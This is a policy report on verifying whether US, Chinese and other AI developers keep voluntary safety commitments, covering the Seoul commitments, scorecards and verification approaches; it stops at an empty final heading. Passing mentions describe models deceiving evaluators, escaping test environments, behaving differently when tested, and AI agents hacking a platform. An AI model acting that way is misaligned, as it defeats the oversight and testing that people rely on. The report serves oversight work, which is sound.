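# How to judge whether rival states' AI developers are keeping shared safety commitments

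## What developers and their governments have promised

Companies in the United States, China and a handful of other countries build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2024 many of them have made public promises about safety. They have promised to test their models for severe dangers and to publish the rules they follow. Some have promised to hold back a model if they cannot make it safe enough. Governments have made promises too. In this report, a commitment is a public promise by a state or company about its own conduct, whether or not it is legally binding. Outsiders can check few of these commitments directly, so a government has to judge from incomplete evidence whether a rival country's developers are keeping theirs.

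### Why rivals promise restraint and fear being alone in it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Two examples from 2026 are Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests such models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Typically the company names a dangerous ability (such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon), describes the tests that would reveal it, and sets out the safeguards it would need before going further. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are both in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

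Rivals have a reason to promise restraint because the dangers of AI cross borders. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the open-source AI platform Hugging Face. The agents were OpenAI's, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). If they had broken into Chinese infrastructure instead, the Chinese government could not have quickly told whether it was an accident or an attack. The United States and China would both be safer if their developers held back until they could prevent such incidents.

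A developer that holds back alone loses customers and months of development but gains little safety, since its rival may release an equally dangerous model anyway. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier development should slow down for safety's sake and that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. He paired the slowdown with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the Chinese government will probably weigh a proposal like that for its competitive effects as well as its safety benefits. Restraint can fail even when both sides act in good faith, if each doubts the other.

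### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

On 21 May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, and Zhipu, the only Chinese company. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) presented the Chinese and Emirati signatures as a major part of the achievement.

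The companies' central promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, but some signatories missed that deadline. The full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Each company also promised to assess its models for severe risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and to set thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable unless it could reduce them. In the strongest clause, each company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

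The signatories promised transparency but created no inspector and no penalty. They made an exception for information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They said they would share more sensitive details with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. Zhipu's confidential details would therefore go to the Chinese government and OpenAI's to the American one, and each government would see only what the other country's companies disclose publicly. Signatories also kept the right to change their approach, as long as they explained the change publicly.

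Four more companies joined in February 2025, the week before the French summit: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China (MLex, 2025). That brought the total to 20, three of them Chinese. The governments at Seoul promised less than the companies did. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed a ministerial statement that aimed to develop shared risk thresholds. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, records that the United States joined the statement and China did not.

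### The Chinese industry commitments, December 2024

Seven months after Seoul, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, organised them. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the first signatories, which include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance's cloud company and two state telecoms groups. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the only companies on both this list and the Seoul one, and Moonshot AI is on neither.

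The signatories made six commitments. They would set up safety teams, test models before releasing or updating them, protect their data, secure their infrastructure, tell the public about their models' capabilities and limits, and research frontier risks. Parts of the wording are close to that of the Seoul commitments, and Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, concluded that the drafters had probably used Seoul as their model. But Singer also found a substantive difference. The Chinese companies promised only to define "realistic safety risk baselines", with no clause on stopping development, whereas the Seoul companies promised to set red lines and to say what they would do on reaching them. The Chinese companies did promise appropriate precautions when releasing open-source models, the area where several of them are strongest.

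The December text has no deadline. Its signatories accepted "the oversight of all stakeholders" without saying how anyone would exercise it. In July 2025 the state think tank behind the initiative, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, launched an expanded version that added commitments on international cooperation and on the misuse of frontier systems. The academy said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing.

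Voluntary pledges in China are more than public relations, because they can lead to regulation, and companies know this. Singer points out that recommendations from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026

Until 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed on very little about AI beyond a statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue now existed. Less than two weeks earlier, American agencies had accused six Chinese firms of copying the output of American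 models. Trump and Xi then confirmed the dialogue during Xi's state visit to Washington. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, with the next round of talks to follow in November, according to the Chinese state announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

The channel's scope is still vague. The United States originally proposed notification of AI incidents that could threaten national security. In a November speech, Bessent described a direct line through which either side could promptly warn the other of "serious incidents", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik. He also expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The public statements do not define "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times'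 *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

Companies, which would usually be the first to know of an incident, have no announced role. Earlier direct lines between the two governments have not always worked. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Still, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification mechanism does not require trust first, because both sides only have to accept that they are vulnerable to the same accidents.

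In October, technical teams from both countries were working on the details of the incident framework, according to UA.News' *US and China discuss AI framework ahead of Xi-Trump meeting*, a second-hand account of a South China Morning Post story. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked about AI. Press accounts of that summit don't mention a separate session of the dialogue, so it's unclear whether officials held the promised November round or the leaders' meeting was meant to count as it.

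The Shenzhen meeting produced one new undertaking. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) set beside Bessent's, Xi told Trump only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The Chinese government's readout promised greater cooperation on AI, and the American side had not yet published one when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. The more specific promise therefore comes from one official's television interview, which is a weak basis for accusing anyone of breaking it.

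### The White House Accord, 29 September 2026

Days after Xi's visit, Trump and the heads of six American companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*), although both companies had signed at Seoul.

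The six companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, and will make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess it. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they reveal. The clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) give no dates.

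The outside auditor is an advance on the Seoul commitments, under which companies had only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". But Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing. The auditor also reports to the company's own board, and a foreign government would learn the result only if somebody chose to release it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

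### The Paris Call, November 2026

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (France, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain), four civil-society groups and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, without the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The declaration remained open to new signatories, which may explain the extra governments. Neither list includes the American or Chinese government, or any Chinese company.

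Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is useful because a company can run a powerful model for months before the public hears of it. Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

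The Paris Call's commitment to verification is weak. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", with no deadline. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks force, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The published versions also differ on verification. The Dutch text and the host government's own version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as the areas that need immediate results. The Canadian version omits "verification" from the list.

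### Which promises cross the rivalry, and which bind

Only the Seoul commitments and the US-China dialogue have parties from both the United States and China. The Paris Call is international but doesn't include parties from both countries. The Chinese industry commitments and the White House Accord were each made within one country. Some of their contents match, but the signatories of one have no obligations to the signatories of the other.

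The overlap between American and Chinese commitments is therefore small. At Seoul, nearly every leading American developer made the same promise as three Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba have made a weaker promise, to a Chinese audience, and Moonshot AI is on neither list of founding signatories. DeepSeek did not make the Seoul commitments, so an American official would be wrong to accuse it of breaking them. Coverage of American developers is also incomplete. Of the companies that signed at Seoul, only OpenAI and Anthropic later signed both the White House Accord and the Paris Call.

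None of these five commitments is legally enforceable. The binding rules are elsewhere, mostly in Chinese law. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and file with regulators before launch, and afterwards it has continuing duties such as labelling AI-generated content. Regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. As Zhao explained to The Indian Express, these duties depend on serving the public, so they may not cover a company that only releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is more ambitious on frontier risks and covers models that deceive their evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves, but it is guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no right of access during training. The American federal approach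 relies on the companies' consent. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order in June led to a wider voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the government had still not published in September, when advocacy groups protested in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Foreign observers can read the Chinese rules, but a Chinese company that skips a required filing has broken Chinese law, not a promise to anyone abroad.

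### Between keeping a promise and breaking it

These commitments are so loose that developers will often neither fully keep nor fully break them. Three patterns of behaviour fall in between.

Partial compliance means keeping only some parts of a commitment, or keeping it late, in form only, or with conditions attached. For example, a Seoul signatory that publishes a safety framework on time but leaves out the thresholds has partially complied.

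Hedging means keeping a commitment while preserving the means to abandon it quickly. For example, a developer might withhold a model that has crossed its danger threshold, as it promised to, but keep the finished model and the necessary computers ready so that it can launch within a day if a competitor does. Calling this a violation would be a false alarm, though the developer's rivals would still have reason to be nervous.

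Selective cooperation means keeping the commitments that serve one's interests and neglecting the others. A government might use the incident channel to warn of criminals misusing AI, because it wants the other side's help, but say nothing when its own military loses control of an AI system.

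## Breaking a promise into claims that can be checked

A government has to settle what full compliance would have been before it can accuse a foreign developer of partial compliance. The wording of the promise often leaves this open. The Chinese companies that signed the December 2024 commitments promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but they did not say what a baseline is, which models need one or when it is due. Without those details, no evidence could show whether a company has kept or broken the promise.

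### Why vague promises are hard to judge

Governments often have good reasons to write vague agreements. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) explains that negotiators can't foresee every case, and that they often settle disagreements with wording that each side can read in its own way. This creates a "zone of ambiguity" in which nobody can say exactly what is allowed. For example, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required certain radars to be on the periphery of each country's territory, but it didn't specify a distance. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and the United States did not react. The next one, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, was about 700 kilometres away. Some observers thought that the American silence had contributed to the choice of site.

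More detail makes a promise easier to check, up to a point. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty had five articles on two or three pages, while the later START treaty on nuclear arms was as long as a telephone book. Chayes and Chayes warned that precision also creates loopholes, because a party can argue that whatever the drafters left out is allowed. This is a serious problem for AI agreements, because a list of required tests can be out of date within a year.

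Kenneth Abbott and colleagues, in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007), judge how loose an agreement is by its obligation (whether the law binds the parties), precision (whether the rules are unambiguous) and delegation (whether a third party has authority to interpret them). The Seoul commitments are low on all three. The verifier (the party checking compliance) therefore has to decide exactly what the commitments require, and the prover (the party being checked) is free to reject that reading.

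For this reason, a verifier should decide how to interpret the promise before looking at the evidence, and if possible agree on that interpretation with the prover. People in China would be suspicious of an American interpretation. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of American industrial policy, because American institutions write the standards for American products. But Dong, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts that even a sincere safety pledge offers the American government little reassurance without outside verification. Dong wants scientists from both countries to decide together which abilities to test and what evidence to require.

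### What a claim has to specify

A claim is a specific statement, drawn from a commitment, that evidence can show to be true or false. To write one, the verifier has to specify who must act, what they must do, to which models, by what date, and what evidence would count for or against it. For example, the commitment "Companies will assess their models for severe risks" might become the claim "Before releasing each of these three models, Zhipu tested whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the test records predate its release."

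Naming the models is important because the Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, which the text defines as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this means that a company a few months behind the leaders has no frontier models and therefore no obligations under the commitments. Most Chinese developers and several Western ones could make that argument. A verifier can prevent this by listing the models covered or by setting a capability threshold that does not rise as the leaders improve.

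### The Seoul promise as five claims

One example is the Seoul promise to set risk thresholds and to stop if no safeguard can keep a model below them. The full text in AGORA also requires that outsiders be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. These parts, together with the deadline and the duty to test, yield five claims about each signatory.

| Claim | Evidence that would count | Can an outsider check it? |
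|---|---|---|
| It published thresholds for severe risks by the French summit in February 2025 | A dated public document | Yes, from public sources |
| Its thresholds are clear enough for others to tell when a model has crossed one | The wording, with the explanation and examples promised at Seoul | Yes, from public sources, with some judgement |
| It tested each frontier model against the thresholds before release | Test records older than the release, and repeat tests | Only in part without access to the company |
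| It has not released, or continued to develop, a model whose risk stayed above a threshold despite safeguards | Outside tests of released models, plus internal test results, training records and decisions | Only in part for released models; unreleased models need access |
| It would stop if no safeguard worked | None until the situation arises | No |

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies, each from one of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by then. The eight signatories missing from the count included all three Chinese ones: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

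Fewer companies pass when the content of their thresholds is checked. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies' policies have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The wording also varies in quality. One of OpenAI's thresholds is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This specifies a type of user, a task and a baseline, although two competent testers could still disagree about "meaningful". xAI's policy commits the company to very little, because it outlines thresholds that xAI "may utilize".

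Each company also chooses its own thresholds, because the governments' plan to develop shared ones does not bind companies. So two developers could both keep the promise while accepting very different levels of danger.

Testing is harder to check. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a report of its tests, but only the company knows whether it tried hard to bring out the model's dangerous abilities. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short brief, concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. The Seoul text asks for tests during training only "as appropriate", so a company that skipped them has not clearly broken the commitment.

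Restraint is even harder to check, because it requires showing that a company has not done something. Releasing a dangerous model would show that the company had broken its promise, but a company that releases only safe models may still be using a more dangerous one internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors look beyond single systems to the whole organisation, including internal deployment, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. Rival governments have no such access to each other's developers. Even domestic evaluators have no right to it in China, and Amodei's proposal to give them employee-level access in the United States was not yet regulation in September 2026, according to The Indian Express.

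No document or inspection can settle whether a company would stop. The duty to stop arises only when a model is too dangerous and no safeguard works, and a company that has never been in that position has neither kept nor broken its promise. The verifier should record this claim as untested, because recording it as kept would credit the company for a decision it has not yet had to make.

### How outsiders could check the claims that need access

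In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which runs international dialogues on AI safety, published a paper on this problem by twelve Chinese and Western authors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". It discusses three approaches to verifying such claims, which it presents as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

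Familiar forms of oversight rely on people with access. Auditors read test records and interview staff, and employees with legal protection can report that the company's public account is false. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to standardise which conclusions a given audit can support. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI generally, and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The scale would help a rival government avoid mistaking a light review for a thorough one. Oversight is best suited to the Seoul claims about testing and internal decisions, because these depend on what people knew and did.

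Lawfare describes how one party can run agreed code on its private data, show another party only the result, and prove mathematically that the right code ran on the right data. In principle, a Chinese developer could use this method to show American officials that it had run an agreed test on the exact model it later released, without handing over the model. Dong points to similar methods, including tamper-evident records of which model ran and what actions it took.

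Infrastructure means the chips and data centres that developers use. A later section covers the monitoring hardware. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, an inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Some recent Nvidia chips can already support credible claims about low-sensitivity computations on a limited scale. For the most sensitive work, governments or companies would first have to invest heavily in data-centre security. Monitoring infrastructure matters most for checking the claim that a company stopped developing a dangerous model, because training a large model leaves traces in the company's chip use even if it publishes nothing.

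Shih and colleagues caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing. Even a perfect proof that a test took place would not show that the test was good, and Dong notes that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### Five ways to keep part of a promise

With separate claims to check, a verifier can say which part of a promise a company has failed to keep, and how. This helps in choosing a response, since a late document calls for a very different one than a secret training run.

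Missing a deadline is the mildest way to break a commitment. In December 2025, by METR's count, eight signatories were about ten months past the Seoul deadline. A late but thorough framework may still be worth more than an empty one published on time, so a verifier should record the date and the content separately.

A company can also comply in form only. In an earlier list, METR noted that IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI. METR counted neither as meeting the commitment. Governments do the same with treaties. World trade rules prohibited import quotas, so when American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese imports, the Nixon administration's lawyers invented the "voluntary restraint agreement". Chayes and Chayes cite this as an example of keeping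 the letter of an obligation while leaving others to argue about its spirit.

Some companies comply for only some of their models, and models used only internally are the easiest to leave out. The research group Concordia AI looked at ten leading Chinese developers and found that only five had reported safety results alongside any release in the past year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Any of those five may have reported results for one model and none for several others it released. Most of the ten never signed at Seoul, so this is evidence about Chinese practice, not about broken Seoul promises.

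A company may promise to hold back a dangerous model unless a competitor releases a similar one. The Seoul text has no such exception, so a signatory that writes one into its own framework has made a narrower promise there than it made at Seoul. A verifier should judge the signatory against both promises.

The hardest failure to catch is a company keeping its promise only by rewriting it. The Seoul text allows such changes, and all twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. Suppose a company's policy requires strong protection against theft for any model above a certain threshold. A new model crosses the threshold, the protection isn't ready, and the company raises the threshold a week before release, which puts it in compliance on launch day. To detect this, the verifier needs dated copies of every version of the policy and must check each model against the version in force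 when the company first learned of the danger. The change may be legitimate, since early thresholds were often guesses, but the verifier should report both that the company followed its current policy and that the policy now requires less.

### What a good record proves

If a developer has lived up to every claim an outsider can check, how much this should reassure its rivals depends on an old dispute about treaties.

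Chayes and Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep their agreements. Governments don't have to sign agreements that go against their interests, and reconsidering every obligation takes a lot of effort, so officials follow the rule by default. They attributed most apparent breaches to unclear terms, a party's limited capacity to do what it promised, or the time that large social and economic changes take. They suggested treating these causes as defences, as a court would, so that a party with a good excuse that acted in good faith has not committed a violation. They also argued that an agreement needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, enough to protect the interests it serves.

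They acknowledged that their starting point was an assumption. They argued that no one can calculate a general rate of compliance, because no one knows how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally high but denied that this was good evidence of how states would treat harder agreements. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether orchestra rehearsals matter. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a rival district that has cut none. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music.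 Governments likewise tend to sign agreements they can keep without much effort.

Downs and colleagues argued that what matters is the "depth of cooperation", meaning how far an agreement requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrated this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter it if the cut is deeper than about 37 percent. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the general implication is that parties that keep a shallow agreement without enforcement may still break a deep one.

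Both sides accept that states sign agreements that suit them. Chayes and Chayes therefore expect states to comply, while Downs and colleagues are unimpressed when they do. I expect unclear terms to explain many of the weak thresholds under the Seoul commitments, since the science of testing is young. Limited capacity is a much poorer excuse for publishing nothing, because a company that can train a frontier model can write a safety framework.

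### Would the developer have done it anyway?

The dispute suggests a practical check, the counterfactual test, in which the verifier takes each claim the developer has lived up to and estimates what the developer would have done without the promise. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines: what the party was doing when it signed, or what it would have done if its existing trend had continued. The more the developer's conduct differs from the baseline, the more its good record helps predict how it will behave when a promise becomes hard to keep.

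Publishing a framework required little change from companies that already had one. The first such policy dates from September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The promise may have influenced other companies. METR's original comparison in August 2024 covered three policies and its December 2025 comparison covered twelve, so most of the twelve probably appeared after the companies had promised them.

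California has since passed Senate Bill 53 (2025), which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, describe their thresholds in it and comply with it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its signatories define measurable tiers of risk. An American company that publishes clear thresholds today may just be obeying the law, although *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that California is still deciding how to implement SB 53. Zhipu probably faces less of this pressure, so a detailed framework from Zhipu would be stronger evidence of commitment than the same document from OpenAI.

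Some tests are better evidence than others that a developer is keeping its promise. Developers measure their models' coding and reasoning anyway, because they need the results to improve the product. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons have less commercial value, so a company that pays for thorough ones and publishes unwelcome results is going further beyond what it would have done without the promise.

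Holding back a finished model is the largest departure, because the company gives up revenue. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it limited Mythos to selected institutions and opened it to the public only after adding safeguards. Even here the baseline is open to dispute, because a company might restrict a model for its reputation or its relations with its government without having made any promise. Dong acknowledges that Anthropic presented the decision as responsible stewardship, but also sees in it a claim to the moral high ground, and observes that access to such models follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records.

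A developer that would have tested its models anyway has still kept its promise to test them, so treating a poor result on the counterfactual test as a breach would be a false alarm. A shallow promise can also be useful later. A company's baseline can fall as competition grows, and a promise that required no change in 2024 may stop it from dropping a test in 2027. Parties can also keep a promise perfectly and achieve nothing. Chayes and Chayes mention the International Whaling Convention, whose members respected every quota, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

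## What companies' published documents show

Public documents are enough to check the first two Seoul claims, that companies have published thresholds and that those thresholds are clear. Researchers have also used such documents to judge many other practices, including how companies test their models and guard them against theft. They usually use a compliance scorecard, which splits a promise into small items and scores each company on each one. Researchers can produce a scorecard without the company's cooperation, so it is often the first evidence a foreign government will have.

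### Which Seoul signatories have published a framework

The simplest scorecard has a single item, the framework itself. Sorting METR's December 2025 count by home country gives a lopsided result.

| Home country | Signatories | Published a framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI) | IBM, Inflection AI |
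| China | 3 | 0 | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 (Naver) | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 (G42) | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | 1 (Cohere) | None |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral AI |

Nvidia has published a framework since an earlier METR list named it among the companies that had not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, still lists Zhipu (under its newer name, Z.ai) and Mistral as signatories with no published framework. Its evidence runs to 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. The institute did not assess MiniMax or 01.AI, so this report relies on the December list for those two.

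This tally supports a firm conclusion because publication was itself the promise. Zhipu cannot answer that it wrote a framework and kept it private.

A count of companies that have published frameworks doesn't show what the frameworks contain, though, and the contents change. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026, from 3.0 to 3.4. METR's comparison two months earlier used version 2.2. Anthropic would be counted as having published throughout, even though version 3.0 weakened its pledge to pause.

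### Turning promises into marks

The fullest worked example of a scorecard covers an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 16 companies in 2023 and 2024. They include red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), watermarking and protecting model weights (the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies, none of which is Chinese.

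The researchers first turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, which were yes-or-no questions. They took the wording of each indicator from the commitments themselves to stay close to what the companies had promised. One commitment, for example, became four questions: does the company empower its trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy, and protect children? Because "empower" is vague, they also wrote criteria. To earn a yes on the first question, a company had to identify such a team and publish something indicating that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

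Next they gathered evidence, using only documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They read each company's main documents, such as technical reports and model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with a model). Then they used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed on each indicator for each company.

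Two team members separately scored each of the 480 pairings as one or zero, citing a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the other 117 until it settled on a score. About half of the final scores were ones, and two people scoring at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. The result, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement, is therefore roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement, even though the commitments had been broken into yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents.

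The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Protection of model weights was the worst area, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it and none got full marks. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual company scores fit the lower figure.)

Some of these averages are misleading, because not every promise applied to every company. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but half of the companies got credit for it even though they made no audio or image models to watermark. The average for weight security was misleadingly low, since some of the companies that scored zero largely do not develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments direct each commitment at the companies it fits.

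The scores also reflect the situation in 2024. Companies published many more safety frameworks after METR's first comparison that August, so a company to which Wang and colleagues gave a low score may have published a good deal since.

### Grades from a panel of experts

A yes-or-no indicator doesn't show whether a test was thorough or token, so the Future of Life Institute asks experts to judge quality. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance, and information sharing.

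The institute's staff gathered evidence for each indicator from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey of the nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades in the domains they knew. They included Stuart Russell of the University of California at Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The staff also explained the Chinese rules relevant to each domain, so that reviewers would not judge Chinese companies by American and European publishing habits. Reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

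| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No | No |
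| Mistral | 0.33 | Yes | No | No |

The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, come from three different countries, which suggests that poor safety practice is not specific to China. However, all three Chinese companies rank in the lower half, and the institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. Under the counterfactual test, even the credit they received is therefore weak evidence of commitment.

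The top four companies are the only ones that both published a framework and answered the survey. The reviewers worked mostly from disclosures, so a company that discloses little will score badly whatever it does in private, though good companies may also disclose more. For example, in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answer. xAI did not answer in 2026, and the institute now records implementation as in progress. This change is not evidence that xAI changed its conduct.

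This index's overall grade does not measure compliance either, because it covers military work, lawsuits over harm to users, whistleblowing policies and other matters on which the Seoul signatories made no promises. DeepSeek received an F for safety frameworks even though it never signed the Seoul commitments. A government that wants to know which companies have kept their promises should use the individual indicators instead of the overall grade.

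### Counting safety results in China

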